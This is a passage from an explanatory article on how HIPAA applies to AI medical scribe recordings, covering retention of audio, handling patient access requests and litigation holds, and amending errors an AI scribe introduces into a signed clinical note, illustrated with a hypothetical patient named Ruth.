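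The amendments define "electronic health record" for the first time in the Privacy Rule. According to Pennic, the definition covers records that clinicians and staff create, gather, manage and consult, including imaging, laboratory and billing data. HIPAA Path explains that when patients direct a provider to send records to someone else, they can request only electronic copies of PHI from an electronic health record. A signed note in the hospital's system clearly qualifies, but audio on a vendor's server that no clinician consults would be hard to fit within the definition. Ruth's own right of access still depends on the designated record set.

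None of the 13 steps in HIPAA Path's checklist deals with scribe audio. The 2021 proposal behind the amendments would have let patients take notes or photographs while inspecting their records, according to Katten's *HHS Proposes Significant Changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*. That is different from recording a consultation, so patients who want to record a visit themselves should check state recording law and the clinic's policy.

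### How long to keep the audio

HIPAA requires providers and vendors to keep compliance documents, such as policies and signed authorizations, for six years, but it sets no retention period for medical records or audio. State laws and other rules determine how long a clinic must keep the signed note. They may also cover the recording, depending on how the state defines a medical record. A clinic might therefore have to keep Ruth's authorization for AI training until 2032 but be allowed to delete the recording within days.

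Some products never save a recording, while some vendors may keep audio for as long as the clinic remains a customer. The clinic in the Sharp HealthCare suit allegedly said audio was kept for about a month. A stated retention period for "recordings" may not cover transcripts, drafts or backups, so a clinic should ask about each.

The case for deleting recordings quickly is that hackers cannot steal a recording that no longer exists, and employees cannot misuse it. Deletion also limits what outsiders can demand in a lawsuit unrelated to the patient's care. Much of a recording, such as a remark about a brother's drinking, never belonged in the medical record.

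The main reason to keep audio is that memory is less reliable. All 17 doctors in the study by Huang and colleagues said transcription errors were a burden, and five reported weaker recall of what patients had told them. A doctor who is unsure whether Ruth fell on the third or the thirteenth can check the recording. The recording can also protect either side in a dispute, by showing that the doctor did warn Ruth about a drug's side effects or that the scribe added a symptom she never mentioned.

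Audio is incomplete evidence, though. Fourteen of the Toronto doctors said their scribes left out nonverbal communication, such as gestures. If Ruth points to her hip and says "it hurts here", the recording will not show where.

A reasonable compromise is to keep audio until the doctor has signed the note and the patient has had a few weeks to read it. The clinic should count those weeks from the signature, because a recording deleted 30 days after the visit cannot be used to check a note signed on day 35. However, the more doctors rely on the audio to check clinical facts, the stronger a patient's claim that it belongs to the designated record set.

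### When a request or a lawsuit arrives

A clinic currently has 30 days to respond to a patient's request for a recording, so audio that is automatically deleted after a month could be gone before the clinic responds, even if it meets the deadline. The clinic should ask the vendor to suspend deletion for that patient on the day the request arrives, and then decide whether she has a right to the file. If the audio belongs to the designated record set, letting the vendor delete it would deny her that right.

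A separate duty to preserve evidence generally begins once a party reasonably expects litigation, even if nobody has filed a complaint. A letter from Ruth's lawyer about a missed fracture would normally be enough. The clinic would then need to preserve the audio, transcript, drafts and editing logs, and tell the vendor to do the same and to alert its subcontractors. A court can penalize a party that fails to preserve relevant evidence. But the duty cannot restore recordings that the clinic had already deleted under a routine schedule.

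A patient who has no right of access to the audio may still obtain it through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. The AMA and its allies argued in the Raphael case that courts should also protect scribe recordings from discovery. The findings Henry quotes concern a patient's request under the state act, so they do not establish that protection.

### Correcting an AI error in the signed note

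Suppose Karen mentions her own diabetes during the visit, the scribe attributes it to Ruth, and Dr Osei signs the note without noticing. HIPAA gives Ruth the right to ask the clinic to amend PHI in the designated record set. The clinic can require a written request with a reason if it has told patients this in advance. It then has 60 days to act and can take one 30-day extension.

The clinic can refuse to amend information that is accurate and complete, or that falls outside the records Ruth has a right to inspect. It can also normally refuse if another organization created the information. It could not use that ground by claiming that the software created the note, because the vendor produced the draft on the clinic's behalf and Dr Osei signed it.

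If the clinic accepts the request, it must identify the affected records and attach or link the correction. HIPAA does not require it to erase the original entry, and many record systems keep earlier versions. The clinic must also make reasonable efforts to inform the people Ruth names and anyone else it knows has the wrong information and might rely on it to her detriment. That could include a specialist who received a referral letter, or the scribe vendor if its software reads old notes when it drafts new ones and might repeat the diabetes in Ruth's next draft.

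If the clinic refuses, it must explain why in writing and let Ruth submit a statement of disagreement. The clinic can add a rebuttal, but when it later discloses the disputed information, it must include her statement or an accurate summary of it. A blood test could settle whether Ruth has diabetes, but a dispute about what she told the doctor is harder to resolve if the audio is gone, since the signed note may then be the only record of the conversation.
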